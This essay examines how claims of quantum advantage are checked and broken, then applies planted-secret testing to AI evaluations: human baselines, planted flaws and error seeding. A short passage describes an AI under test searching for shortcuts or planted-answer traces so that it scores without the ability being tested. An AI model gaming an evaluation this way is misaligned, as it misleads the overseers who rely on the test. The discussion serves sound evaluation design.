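In *The Quantum Advantage Bind*, the philosopher of physics Amit Hagar reports that researchers who build neutral-atom quantum computers now cite that episode when they warn that a custom-built task may look hard only because nobody has studied it.

D-Wave's machines are annealers, whose operators set the couplings between thousands of qubits and let the whole system evolve instead of applying a sequence of gates. In March 2025 D-Wave published a simulation of disordered magnets on four types of lattice. It estimated that a classical computer using a tensor network that arranges the qubits in a line would need nearly a million years to match the largest cases. By the time that work was in print, Tindall's group had already responded in a preprint, using tensor networks shaped like the lattices. Scientific American noted that rivals could respond this early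 because D-Wave had posted a preliminary report a year before publication. The final version of the group's paper appeared in *Science* on 21 May 2026. According to Physics World's *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, the classical errors were lower than the annealer's on the cylindrical and diamond lattices and about the same on the cubic one. Where the method works, the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of qubits.

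D-Wave (2026) replied five days later that its result stands, because Tindall's group had not attempted the most complex lattice or the largest three-dimensional ones, and had not calculated every quantity that D-Wave measured. D-Wave is right about these omissions, and the Flatiron Institute's announcement went too far in using the word "overturned". But the million years was the time needed by one classical method, and a much faster method now exists for three of the lattice types. D-Wave also cites its own research to show that belief propagation fails when the magnets in a three-dimensional lattice are strongly coupled. That research used a quantum processor as the reference, so it will persuade only people who already trust the processor in those cases. Even if belief propagation does fail there, some other classical method might work.

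Q-CTRL, which sells control software for quantum computers, claimed a 3,000-fold speed advantage in simulating electrons that hop along a chain. Feedbagel's *GPU-Accelerated Classical Simulation Narrows Quantum Advantage Claim for Fermi-Hubbard Model* (2026) summarises a reply from June 2026, in which researchers ran the classical simulation on four modern GPUs and made more use of the problem's symmetries. A calculation as detailed as Q-CTRL's best classical one took about 100 minutes, which reduced the quantum computer's speed advantage to 36-fold. With larger networks, the researchers also resolved a highly entangled stretch that Q-CTRL's classical run had not, and continued past the point where the quantum experiment ended.

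### Did the machines work?

These simulations showed that people had underestimated classical computers, not that the quantum computers had malfunctioned. In several cases, they were the best evidence that the machines had worked. For instance, Liu and colleagues' calculation confirmed the score of Google's 2019 strings, and Tindall's group obtained results that agreed with D-Wave's. IBM's processor matched the exact answers on the circuits for which anyone could compute them.

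Hagar's slogan for this is "Checkable means matchable. Unmatchable means unchecked." It fairly describes the experiments in the table, because the only full check available was to do the same computation classically. It does not hold for every problem, and Hagar acknowledges that factoring is an exception.

A claim of quantum advantage can fail because the quantum device doesn't work as reported or because the estimate of the classical running time is wrong. If Sycamore had been returning noise, nobody should have trusted Google's methods for estimating fidelity on later machines. Since only the estimate of 10,000 years was wrong, the confirmed score is a reason to trust those methods more.

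### The experiments nobody has simulated

Random circuit sampling experiments continued after 2019. USTC used 56 qubits in 2021 and later 83, Google used 70, and Quantinuum used 56 and then 98. As far as Hangleiter knows, nobody has simulated any of these experiments. He thinks USTC's first could probably be simulated, since one estimate was that it would take a few days on thousands of GPUs. He would consider major progress on simulating the others a breakthrough.

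The newer experiments are harder to simulate partly because they are larger. Ninety-eight qubits have 35 trillion times as many amplitudes as 53. Higher fidelity also makes simulation harder, because a simulator only has to match the fidelity of the experiment. Hangleiter puts fidelity at around 0.1% for the superconducting machines and around 10% for Quantinuum's trapped ions, so imperfection reduces the work of simulation by a factor of about a thousand for the superconducting machines but only about ten for Quantinuum's. Quantinuum's machine can also connect any qubit with any other, so its circuits have no natural line along which to cut them.

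Hagar (2026), in *The NISQ Trap*, is much more pessimistic about the whole record. NISQ ("noisy intermediate-scale quantum") machines lack full error correction. Hagar counts more than forty announcements of advantage since 2018 and concludes that all but one of the flagship demonstrations lost their claim to advantage within eighteen months. He argues that this happened because noisy machines can run only short or highly structured circuits, which are the ones classical methods compress best. This explanation fits the IBM, D-Wave and Q-CTRL cases well.

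The tally is less convincing, because Hagar counts a demonstration as lost if someone reproduced it, showed that it had structure a classical computer could exploit, or proved a theorem covering experiments of its type. One of his examples is a simulation of electrons on a trapped-ion machine. A classical algorithm can simulate it when the electrons do not interact, but would need about 10^25 samples for the hardest interacting case, and Hagar himself says that the experiment's central claim stands. Google's 2019 experiment also meets the eighteen-month deadline only if an earlier, weaker result counts, because Pan and colleagues' simulation came two years after Google's announcement.

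For the large random circuits, the argument that classical methods have caught up rests on a theorem. Hagar concedes that nobody has replicated the strings that Google's newer chip, Willow, produced in 2024, but says that a general result on noisy circuits covered that kind of experiment within ten months. Scott Aaronson, in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, replied in July 2026 that the algorithm behind that result still takes time exponential in the depth of the circuit. Hagar answered in the comments that a further theorem in the same paper removes the dependence on depth. That theorem assumes that correlations in the noisy state decay quickly enough, and Hagar accepts that it describes how the difficulty of simulation grows with size, not how long any actual experiment would take to simulate.

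Aaronson agrees that noisy machines without error correction eventually become easy to simulate as they grow, but he argues that the existing runs of about 100 qubits have not reached that stage, since they still produce a measurable XEB. Hagar objects that this XEB is itself an extrapolation. The objection is a fair criticism of how well anyone can verify these experiments, but it doesn't provide a way to simulate them. Aaronson has the stronger argument about whether today's classical computers can do what the largest machines reportedly did. The two hardly disagree about whether such machines could keep their lead indefinitely without error correction.

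Hagar's one exception is Google's Quantum Echoes experiment of October 2025, which measured how a disturbance spreads through 65 qubits. Google claimed that its quantum computer was 13,000 times faster than a classical computer. The paper's supplement describes a classical shortcut that would take minutes to hours per circuit, compared with 2.1 hours for the quantum computer. Google's team excluded the shortcut because nobody could determine its error at that size. The size of the advantage therefore depends on whether to count a classical method whose answers nobody can check.

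### Estimating the best that humans can do

"No human can do this" is the same kind of claim as "no classical computer can do this". Each is an estimate of a rival's best effort, based on attempts that fell short. In the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions*, Tindall describes his group's usual reaction to a new quantum claim: "Did you try this? Did you try that?" Anyone shown a human baseline should ask who tried, how many times, for how long, with what tools and for what pay.

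*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, turns some of these questions into requirements. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences between their test and the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three developers with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none.

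*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models plan machine learning experiments. On each of eight tasks, the participant gets a research problem, up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU and up to 120 hours in total. The participant chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate AI writes and runs the code for everyone. Performance on hidden test data determines the score, so no judge has to decide whose ideas were better.

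The human baseline came from 24 people with research experience related to the tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each was paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and the cost of their time was put at $119 an hour. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

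The comparison is strict in that it sets Opus 5.5's average over repeated runs, normally six per task, against the best human attempt. But it is lenient in how few experts it included, with 24 across eight tasks, or an average of three per task. If experts' results followed a bell curve, the best of three would on average lie about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. More experts could only have improved the best human result, and the lower end of the interval, 1.15, leaves little room for that.

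Outsiders also cannot now raise the human baseline set by 24 people, because Jaffe and Sherburn sensibly keep their tasks secret so that the answers don't end up in training data. Google, by contrast, published its circuits and strings, so for years anyone with a better idea could attack the 10,000-year estimate, and the fame of the claim was a reason to try. A human baseline is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of millions, as Google's estimate was, but a much smaller error could erase a margin of 2.3.

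The results also depend on the test conditions. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scoring method available, so nobody knows how far their efficiency would have fallen without it. However, a comparison at equal cost would probably have favoured the AI more, since an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123.

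Other recent tests use different human baselines. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals and scored them by agreement with experienced researchers. Humans reached an estimated 77% and the model Fable 5 reached 60%. This scoring can show that a model has worse judgement than the researchers, but a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, used the published work of one leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Published work represents far more effort than a few paid days, but this baseline comes from only one scholar.

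### Should the humans have AI too?

The experts in TasteVal had an AI to write their code but could not use one to design experiments or interpret results. The rule makes sense because Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to isolate those two skills. But it means the baseline is an expert with partial AI help, rather than an unaided human or a researcher working as many now do.

There is a good case for letting people use AI tools when they are compared with an AI. Nobody handicaps the classical side in a quantum comparison, and Q-CTRL's advantage shrank from 3,000-fold to 36-fold because someone gave the classical side better hardware and software. A laboratory deciding whether its researchers still contribute anything needs to compare the AI working alone with researchers who have the best tools available. Tests of people who check an AI's work should also let them use AI, since they will presumably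 have other AIs to help them on the job.

The tools may include the model under test. A person who copies the model's answer will tie with it, and the comparison then doesn't measure human ability. Even if that model is excluded, the baseline will change every time a company releases another one. The practical solution is to measure people both without AI and with named, dated models other than the one under test, and to report the two results separately. An AI that beats only the unaided group is superhuman in the ordinary sense, but people with tools may still be able to do its job. TasteVal supports a claim between the two, because the experts it tested had an AI to write their code but not to advise them. Opus 5.5 planned experiments more efficiently than the best of about three such experts per task.

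## Can a test hide the answer where only the examiner can find it?

If a quantum computer can do random circuit sampling that no classical computer can match, its output is also too hard for anyone to check. Aaronson (2022), in *Summer 2022 Quantum Supremacy Updates*, concluded that any advantage shown this way would be "fragile and contingent". He wanted a test that near-term quantum computers could run and a classical computer could check efficiently, with theoretical reasons to believe that the quantum advantage grows with problem size.

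Every known test lacked one of these properties. Random circuit sampling had no efficient check. Factoring and the cryptographic tests that theorists had begun to design needed far better machines. Some quantum methods for optimisation run on existing machines and give answers that anyone can check, but there was little reason to think they would beat classical methods. Aaronson proposed that the examiner build a secret structure into the circuit, so that only the examiner could check the output efficiently.

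### A hidden bias

Shepherd and Bremner (2008), in *Instantaneous Quantum Computation*, had proposed a test of this kind fourteen years earlier. It uses circuits whose gates can be applied in any order. Each gate acts on some subset of the qubits, so a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for each gate and a column for each qubit, describes the whole circuit.

The examiner keeps a secret string of the same length as the output. A returned string passes if it has an even number of 1s in the positions where the secret has a 1. If the secret is 10110, those are the first, third and fourth positions. The string 11010 has two 1s there, so it passes. Random strings pass half the time. In Shepherd and Bremner's scheme, a quantum computer's strings pass 85.4% of the time, and strings from the best classical cheating method they knew pass 75% of the time. About 500 strings are enough to tell these two rates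 apart reliably, compared with the 30 million that Google collected in 2019. Before checking, the examiner discards duplicates and strings of all 0s, which would pass whatever the secret is.

The bias depends only on the rows with an odd number of 1s in the marked positions. To plant it, the examiner takes a block of such rows from a well-studied error-correcting code, which fixes the bias at 85.4%, and adds about as many random rows with an even number of 1s in those positions, which don't affect the bias. The examiner then shuffles the rows and mixes the columns, keeping track of how the secret changes. Shepherd and Bremner posted a challenge table online with a $25 prize, along with the program that generated the table.

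The scheme failed because the cheat that passed 75% of the time could be adapted to find the secret. The cheat picks two random groups of columns, selects the rows that have an odd number of 1s in each group, and adds those rows together, writing 1 wherever the total is odd. Because of the code in the hidden block, every group of columns is one of two types, "odd" or "even". The resulting string fails the examiner's check only if both groups are odd, which happens a quarter of the time.

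In 2019 Gregory Kahanamoku-Meyer fixed the first group and varied only the second. If the fixed group is even, which happens half the time, every string made this way passes. Each string then gives an equation for the secret, which must mark an even number of the string's 1s, and enough equations narrow the secret down to a few candidates. If no candidate works, the cheat starts again with a different first group. A classical prover who has the secret can easily invent strings with the right bias without simulating the circuit, according to Bremner, Cheng and Ji's *Instantaneous Quantum Polynomial-Time Sampling and Verifiable Quantum Advantage* (2023).

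Shepherd and Bremner had conjectured that recognising tables with such a hidden block is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But NP-completeness concerns a problem's hardest cases, and the recipe produced only easy ones.

Bremner and colleagues repaired the scheme by hiding randomly chosen codes instead of one famous family. They also let the examiner adjust the strength of the bias by choosing a number g. The share of strings that pass minus the share that fail is 2^(−g/2). With g = 1 the difference is 0.707, which corresponds to the original pass rate of 85.4%. With g = 4 it is 0.25, a pass rate of 62.5%, and the examiner needs more strings to detect the bias. They showed that a generalised version of Kahanamoku-Meyer's attack would take exponential time if the examiner chose the parameters well. David Gross and Dominik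 Hangleiter then found other attacks, described in *Secret extraction attacks against obfuscated IQP circuits* (2023). They recovered a 300-bit secret set as a challenge, helped by a statistical pattern that a truly random table would not contain. Bremner and colleagues adjusted their construction again, but in September 2026 Hangleiter still regarded it as an open question whether anyone can plant such secrets safely.

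### One string that stands out

A simpler secret is a single output string. In *On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling*, Aaronson and Zhang (2024) proposed "peaked" circuits, which look random but return one particular string far more often than any other. The examiner knows that string. If the machine returns it in a tenth of its runs, it should appear about five times in fifty runs. A 56-qubit circuit has about 72 quadrillion possible outputs, so nobody will guess the right one.

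The examiner first has to make such a circuit, and random circuits almost never have a peak. Aaronson and Zhang started with random layers of gates, then added more layers and tuned them until one string stood out. This works only for circuits small enough to simulate classically, so a rival could also find any peak the examiner planted this way.

The peak can also help a classical rival simulate the circuit. *Classical simulation of peaked shallow quantum circuits* (Bravyi, Gosset and Liu, 2023) proved that a classical computer can simulate peaked circuits of small fixed depth in not much more than polynomial time, although it probably can't do so for all circuits of that depth, peaked or not. Suppose that 56 output bits are independent and the peak has a probability of 10%. Each bit must then agree with the peak about 96% of the time, so a typical output differs from it in only two or three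 places, and a simulator can ignore nearly all the other strings. The bits in a shallow circuit are close enough to independent for a version of this argument to work, so a peaked circuit has to be deep to be hard to simulate.

The start-up BlueQubit found a way to build deep peaked circuits. It tuned a shallow circuit to have a peak, then inserted a long block of gates followed by the same block in reverse. The two halves cancel, so the peak survives however long the block is. To disguise the cancellation, BlueQubit changed the gates in overlapping patches and scrambled the order of the qubits. In October 2025, Gharibyan and Mullath reported in *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* that Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2 machine had found the peak of their largest circuit, with about 2,000 two-qubit gates, in under two hours. IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, a public record of such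 contests, lists BlueQubit's estimate that its classical method would take 3.2 million years.

BlueQubit published the circuits and invited people to solve them. By February 2026, according to IBM, new classical methods could solve them in between a few seconds and an hour. Kremer and Dupuis (2026), in *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*, describe one of these methods, which solved the largest circuit in 4,059 seconds on a single GPU. It starts in the middle of the circuit and works outwards, multiplying in gates from both sides so that they cancel. BlueQubit had tried this attack and reported that the scrambled qubit order defeated it, because the compressed description of the gates kept growing. Kremer and Dupuis added a step that tries swapping neighbouring qubits whenever the description gets too large, and keeps each swap that makes it smaller. This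 undoes the scrambling without any knowledge of how BlueQubit had done it. The peak appeared in about 110 of 1,000 samples, close to the 10% BlueQubit had designed for.

The quantum computer had still passed an honest test by returning a string that only BlueQubit knew. That is better evidence that the machine worked than any extrapolated XEB. But the test was not sound, because a prover without a quantum computer could return the same string.

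Kahanamoku-Meyer's attack finds the secret without doing the computation. Kremer and Dupuis carry out the computation, but only because planting the secret made it easy, and they say their method would stall on an ordinary random circuit. Neither attack shows a general ability to simulate quantum circuits. A correct answer to a planted problem shows that the solver found the secret, but it shows the intended ability only if there is no easier way to find the secret.

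### Better hiding places

Kremer and Dupuis think the weakness comes from designing a peak and then disguising it, however good the disguise. They would prefer a peak that comes from a problem already believed to be hard, as in quantum factoring, where the most likely outputs reveal the factors. For nearer-term machines, they point to Hidden Code Sampling, which gets its peaks from the structure of error-correcting codes. Abhinav Deshpande, Hangleiter and others proposed it in *Peaked quantum advantage using error correction* (2025). Checking takes far less time than simulating, though the hardness of typical cases is still a conjecture.

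Yan (2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Advantage via Clifford Obfuscation*, disguises a Clifford circuit, a type that classical computers simulate easily, by rewriting it patch by patch until its gates look random. The examiner keeps the original and uses it to calculate the ideal probabilities. In simulations with 12 qubits, the gate settings looked uniformly random, and a program for simplifying circuits made little progress. Yan offers no proof of security and acknowledges that subtler patterns may remain. The simulations are only modest evidence of security, because BlueQubit's circuits had also withstood the attacks their designers tried.

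In *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation*, Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues (2026) replace trial and error with a proof that rests on a large assumption. They assume that a classical computer can disguise quantum circuits so that, when two circuits of the same size do the same thing, nobody can feasibly tell which one a disguised version came from. The examiner tosses a coin to choose between a circuit that flips one bit and a circuit that does nothing, then disguises the chosen circuit. The prover runs it and reports the bit. A prover who guesses would pass twenty rounds about once in a million attempts.

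Suppose a classical program could read the coin toss from the disguised circuit. Take any yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer, and build a circuit that computes the answer, flips the bit if the answer is yes, and then reverses the computation. Overall, this circuit either flips the bit or leaves it alone, so its disguised version is indistinguishable from one of the examiner's. The program could therefore answer every such question, and quantum computers would have no advantage. So if they do have an advantage (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), no classical program can read the coin toss. However, nobody knows how to build such a disguise from standard cryptographic assumptions.

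### Planting answers for an AI

The same idea works for AI wherever a problem is much easier to build than to solve. An examiner can take a minute to delete one safety check from a million-line program, then ask an AI to find the flaw. An examiner can also add a faint tumour to a healthy scan. This would remove the difficulty in Manheim's example of the AI that sees cancers invisible to doctors, because the hospital would know that what looked like a false alarm was correct. The examiner does not need to be able to find the flaw or the tumour by searching for it.

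Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones an AI has missed, a technique that software engineers call error seeding. Suppose an examiner plants 50 flaws in a program, and the AI finds 40 of them along with 120 real ones. If it finds real flaws at the same 80% rate, the program had 150 and the AI missed 30. But real flaws may be harder to find, and the planted ones cannot show whether they are. If the AI catches only 40% of the real flaws, the program had 300 and the AI missed 180.

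Planted flaws may also be easier to find for reasons unrelated to skill. If the original program is public, the AI can compare the two versions and spot the check that was removed without understanding security. Developers also often test whether a language model can use a long document by inserting a sentence and asking the model to find it. If the sentence is about pizza and the document is about tax law, the model only has to look for what doesn't belong.

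Synthetic data has a similar problem. Suppose an examiner simulates the records of 10,000 patients and makes a drug work only in people with a particular combination of three genes out of a thousand. There are 166 million such combinations, too many for a person to check but not for a computer, so a test meant to measure scientific insight may end up measuring exhaustive search. And if the rest of the data is random, the planted effect is the only real pattern in it. Real medical records are full of correlations unrelated to the drug, and much of the skill lies in telling these apart from the drug's effect.

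Traces of the answer can be hard to avoid even in pure logic. Suppose an examiner secretly chooses answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The examiner then writes random rules, each listing proposed answers to three of the questions, and keeps 100,000 rules in which at least one proposed answer matches the secret one. The solver has to find answers that satisfy every rule. Nobody knows a fast way to solve the hardest puzzles of this type.

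This test is easy to beat by counting. Three proposals can be right or wrong in eight ways, and the examiner has excluded only the case where all three are wrong. Any given proposal is right in four of the seven remaining cases, so the proposals match the secret 57% of the time instead of 50%. Each question comes up in about 300 rules, and choosing the majority answer for each question gets about 99% of them right. Keeping only the rules in which exactly one or all three of the proposals are right would prevent this, because each proposal would then be right exactly half the time, but it would leave the test open to an algebraic attack. Every rule would contain an odd number of right proposals, which makes it an equation of the kind that Kahanamoku-Meyer solved, and the same algebra recovers the whole secret.

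### Who looks for the shortcut?

A quantum computer only runs the circuit it receives. Human researchers found the shortcuts described above, sometimes after years of work. But an AI under test can look for a shortcut itself, and its training may have taught it to. The more capable the AI is, the more likely it is to notice a trace that the examiner missed. So a weaker examiner who finds no shortcut can't safely conclude that none exists.

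The examiner can at least follow cryptographers in publishing the method and hiding only the secret. Shepherd and Bremner released their code, and BlueQubit released its circuits, which allowed others to discover that the tests were unsound. A fixed AI test such as TasteVal has to stay secret, so critics can't examine it. A generator of planted problems avoids this conflict because it can produce new secrets for every test while outsiders study how it works. These outsiders could try to solve its problems with simple programs that plainly lack the ability being tested. If a program that counts proposals or compares files does well, an AI that has learned to do the same might also do well.

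Even if an answer is perfectly hidden, finding it may not show that the prover can solve natural problems. Gheorghiu and colleagues have a second protocol that addresses this for quantum computers. The examiner mixes circuits with known answers among circuits whose answers the examiner wants, and disguises them all. The prover can't tell them apart, so it can't be careful only with the known ones. An AI examiner could likewise scatter planted flaws through code that people want audited. But no theorem guarantees that planted flaws look like natural ones. A programmer who misunderstands how two parts of a system interact makes a different sort of mistake from an examiner who deletes a line. One could test for this by asking the AI, or another model, to sort planted flaws from natural ones that people have already confirmed. If it sorts them better than chance, the AI's score on planted flaws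 may not carry over to natural ones. Even if it can't, the test includes only natural flaws that people managed to find, and flaws beyond human reach might be different.

Planting also requires an examiner who can build a problem without being able to solve it. This is possible for factoring and for finding a deleted safety check. It is much less clear how anyone would plant a good research question, or a military strategy better than any general's. The examiner would have to know that the hidden answer was the best one, and for most such questions nobody knows how to construct the problem around the answer. An examiner can invent a simulated world with its own laws of physics and ask an AI to discover them, but this only tests the AI on laws that the examiner could write down.

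## What do cryptographic tests of quantum computers prove?

Shepherd and Bremner, and later BlueQubit, invented new ways to hide a secret, and nobody knew how weak they were until somebody broke them. Encryption relies on other methods that have survived much longer. *A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness* (Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) uses one of these to build a test whose results a classical computer can check quickly without trusting the machine being tested. A machine that passes must be quantum, unless its owner can solve a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can feasibly solve.

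### One output, two inputs

The test needs a function where each output comes from exactly two inputs. Anyone can compute the function, but finding two inputs with the same output (a "claw") should be infeasible without a secret key (the "trapdoor").

Squaring comes close to this. For example, squaring the whole numbers up to 38 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 gives 16 for both 4 and 18, since 18² is 324, or 4 × 77 + 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work back from 16 to both inputs. Finding both inputs also reveals the factors, because the inputs' sum, 22, is a multiple of 11 and their difference, 14, is a multiple of 7. With a 600-digit number in place of 77, finding a claw would be as hard as factoring the number.

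A round of the test goes as follows:

1. The verifier makes a function together with its trapdoor and sends the prover only the function.
2. The prover sends back one output, such as 16, and is now committed to one pair of inputs.
3. The verifier tosses a coin and asks either for an input that gives this output or for an "equation" that links the two inputs.
4. The verifier checks the reply, using the trapdoor if it is an equation.

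The equation is a string of 0s and 1s. In binary, 4 is 000100 and 18 is 010010, so they differ in the second, fourth and fifth positions. As in Shepherd and Bremner's test, the prover's string passes if it has an even number of 1s in those positions and is not all 0s. But here the secret positions depend on the output the prover sent.

A quantum computer starts with equal amplitudes for all the inputs, applies the function to this state and measures only the output. If the output is 16, only 4 and 18 still have nonzero amplitudes. When the verifier asks for an input, the machine measures the remaining qubits and gets 4 or 18 at random. When the verifier asks for an equation, the machine first applies an operation called a Hadamard gate to each of these qubits and then measures them. The gates make the contributions from 4 and 18 add up or cancel. They cancel for every string with an odd number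 of 1s in the three positions where 4 and 18 differ in binary, so the machine never gets those strings. The machine doesn't find the claw in either case, because the measurement uses up the state, and with a large function another run would almost certainly give a different output.

### Rewinding a classical prover

A classical prover can easily pass 75% of rounds by choosing an input, computing its output and sending the output to the verifier. It always passes when the verifier asks for an input, and it can guess the equation correctly half the time.

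Suppose a classical program answered each kind of question correctly 99% of the time. Its owner could run it until it sent an output, save a copy of its memory and ask for an input. The owner could then restore the copy and ask for an equation about the same output, a technique cryptographers call rewinding. Both replies would be right in at least 98% of attempts, giving the owner one input and a fact about the other. Brakerski and colleagues proved that, for their function, nobody can get both much more than half the time without solving a problem called learning with errors. A classical program that passed the test could therefore be used to break codes that rely on this problem.

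Rewinding does not work on a quantum computer, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it to answer the first question destroys the information needed to answer the second. A quantum prover can therefore answer either question, but not both.

Learning with errors means solving a large set of linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock. If the equations were exact, ordinary algebra would be enough to find the unknowns, much as it was in Kahanamoku-Meyer's attack. But each step of the algebra combines several of the errors, and the combined error grows until it is too large for this method to work. The two inputs of every claw differ by exactly these unknowns, so anyone who found a claw would have solved the equations.

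The same argument limits a prover who is imperfect at both questions. Let p be the share of input questions that the prover passes and q the share of equation questions. Rewinding gives two correct replies in at least p + q − 1 of attempts. If the input is wrong, which anyone can see by computing the function, the owner can choose a fresh input and guess its equation, which works half the time. That adds (1 − p)/2. The total cannot noticeably exceed 1/2, so

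p + 2q ≤ 2

apart from a margin that vanishes as the functions get larger. The easy cheat, with p = 1 and q = 1/2, is exactly at the limit.

### Trials on eleven qubits

Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements*, ran the test on a trapped-ion computer with up to 11 qubits. The machine had to measure the output while keeping the other qubits intact for the second question. Light from a measurement can disturb neighbouring ions, so the team first moved the groups of ions about half a millimetre apart. They tried four functions:

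| Function | Passed input question | Passed equation question | Average | Classical limit for the equation question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | 71.0% | 73.4% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 60.1% | 73.7% | 66.9% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 70.4% | 71.2% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 74.0% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 63.0% |

The last column shows the highest q that a classical prover could reach with the same score on the input question. The machine exceeded this limit every time, by at least six standard deviations. Yet all four averages are below 75%, so a verifier who only counted passes would have ranked the machine below the easy cheat. The verifier has to choose the right scoring rule before seeing the results.

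The team also ran a version based on squaring. This version needs an extra round of questions because squaring lacks a property that the simpler proof relies on. The machine beat the classical limit for the numbers 8, 15 and 16 but not for 21, which required the deepest circuit.

Lewis, Zhu and colleagues (2022) removed the second question in *Experimental implementation of an efficient test of quantumness*. They used a hash function, which turns each input into a random-looking 0 or 1. The prover's string must satisfy an equation that includes the hashes of both inputs. A classical prover who knows only one input can compute only one hash, and so passes half the time. The quantum computer, again using 11 qubits, made 18,000 attempts on each of four functions and passed between 69.2% and 78.3% of the time.

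None of these runs ruled out cheating by a classical computer in practice. The secret in Lewis and colleagues' functions was only two bits long, so a classical computer could have tried all four possibilities. They say that running the test on 11 qubits does not show quantum advantage. In the earlier experiment, the apparatus's own control system acted as the verifier, and the team had programmed the verifier's choices in advance. The runs did show that real hardware can carry out the steps of these tests.

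A convincing test needs much larger functions. Brakerski and colleagues estimated that about 2,000 qubits would give 50 bits of security, meaning an attack would take about a quadrillion steps. A supercomputer might complete those steps quickly, so a test of that size would presumably also need a deadline. Zhu and colleagues put the requirement at about 1,600 qubits, and Lewis and colleagues at about 1,000 qubits and 100,000 layers of gates. By comparison, Google's random circuits had 53 qubits and 20 cycles. Computing a cryptographic function takes long sequences of exact arithmetic, whereas a random circuit can use whatever gates the hardware performs best.

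Theorists have since tried to make these tests less demanding. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) describes one approach that needs only one message in each direction. The verifier sends either a function with two inputs for each output or one with a single input for each output, and the prover can't tell which. The prover replies with an output and an equation. If the function has two inputs for each output, the verifier checks the equation. Otherwise, the verifier only checks that the output is valid. The hidden choice of function replaces the coin toss, so the machine no longer has to hold a fragile state while it waits for a question.

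### From "it is quantum" to "it computed this correctly"

A machine could pass the trapdoor test and still give wrong answers to everything else. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether someone with only a classical computer could check the result of any quantum computation. Solutions before 2018 gave the verifier either a small quantum computer or two quantum provers that could not communicate. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) showed how a verifier with no quantum equipment could do it with one prover.

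Her method starts from a known way to turn a yes-or-no quantum computation into a set of constraints on a quantum state, each involving only a few qubits. If the answer is yes, some state comes close to satisfying all the constraints, whereas if the answer is no, every state falls noticeably short. A verifier with a trusted measuring device could therefore check a yes answer by asking the prover for such a state and measuring it. The device only needs to measure qubits directly or after a Hadamard gate.

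In Mahadev's protocol, the verifier cannot measure qubits, so the prover must measure them, and the protocol must prevent it from cheating. The verifier secretly chooses a Hadamard or direct measurement for each qubit and sends the prover a corresponding function. A function for a Hadamard measurement has two inputs for each output, while one for a direct measurement has a single input for each output, which lets whoever holds the trapdoor work out the qubit's value from the output. The prover cannot tell the two kinds of function apart. It links each qubit to its function and sends back the outputs, which commit it to a state.

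The verifier then chooses at random between two kinds of round. In a test round, the prover must return inputs that match the outputs. In the other kind, the prover measures every qubit after a Hadamard gate and returns the results. For some qubits, the verifier ignores the reported result and reads the value from the earlier output. For the rest, the verifier uses the trapdoor to determine whether to flip the reported bit. The prover doesn't know which measurements count or what the decoded results are, so it cannot adjust them to satisfy the constraints.

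Mahadev proved that if a prover always passes, no efficient computation can distinguish the decoded results from measurements of a real quantum state. The prover may choose any state, but if the true answer is no, no state will satisfy the constraints well enough. The guarantee weakens quickly with failures, because a prover who fails a share p of the time may report results that differ from a real state's by about √p. A 1% failure rate therefore allows a discrepancy of about 10%.

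Mahadev's proof assumes that even quantum computers cannot solve learning with errors. Her protocol cannot rely on factoring instead, because the prover may have a powerful quantum computer, which could factor the number and find the trapdoor. The trapdoor test can use factoring because it only has to rule out cheating by classical computers.

All this makes the protocol very demanding to run. The prover has to evaluate a cryptographic function for every qubit of the state. At the sizes estimated above, a 100-qubit state would take about 100,000 qubits if the machine could reuse none of them. The verifier also needs many runs. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019) puts a cheating prover's chance of passing one run at no more than 75%, so it takes about fifty successful runs to bring that chance below one in a million. According to *Theoretical and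 Experimental Perspectives of Quantum Verification* (2021), the protocol was not feasible with the technology of the time at reasonable security settings, even on hardware without errors. *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation* (2022) reports running a simplified version on an eight-qubit processor, where checking the computation required considerably more accurate operations than performing it.

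### A deadline of two seconds

Random circuits can also test an untrusted prover if the prover has to answer quickly. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, used this idea to obtain random bits from a company's quantum computer over the internet. The customer wants to know that the company did not choose the bits in advance. A classical simulation can't provide that assurance, because its owner can predict its output.

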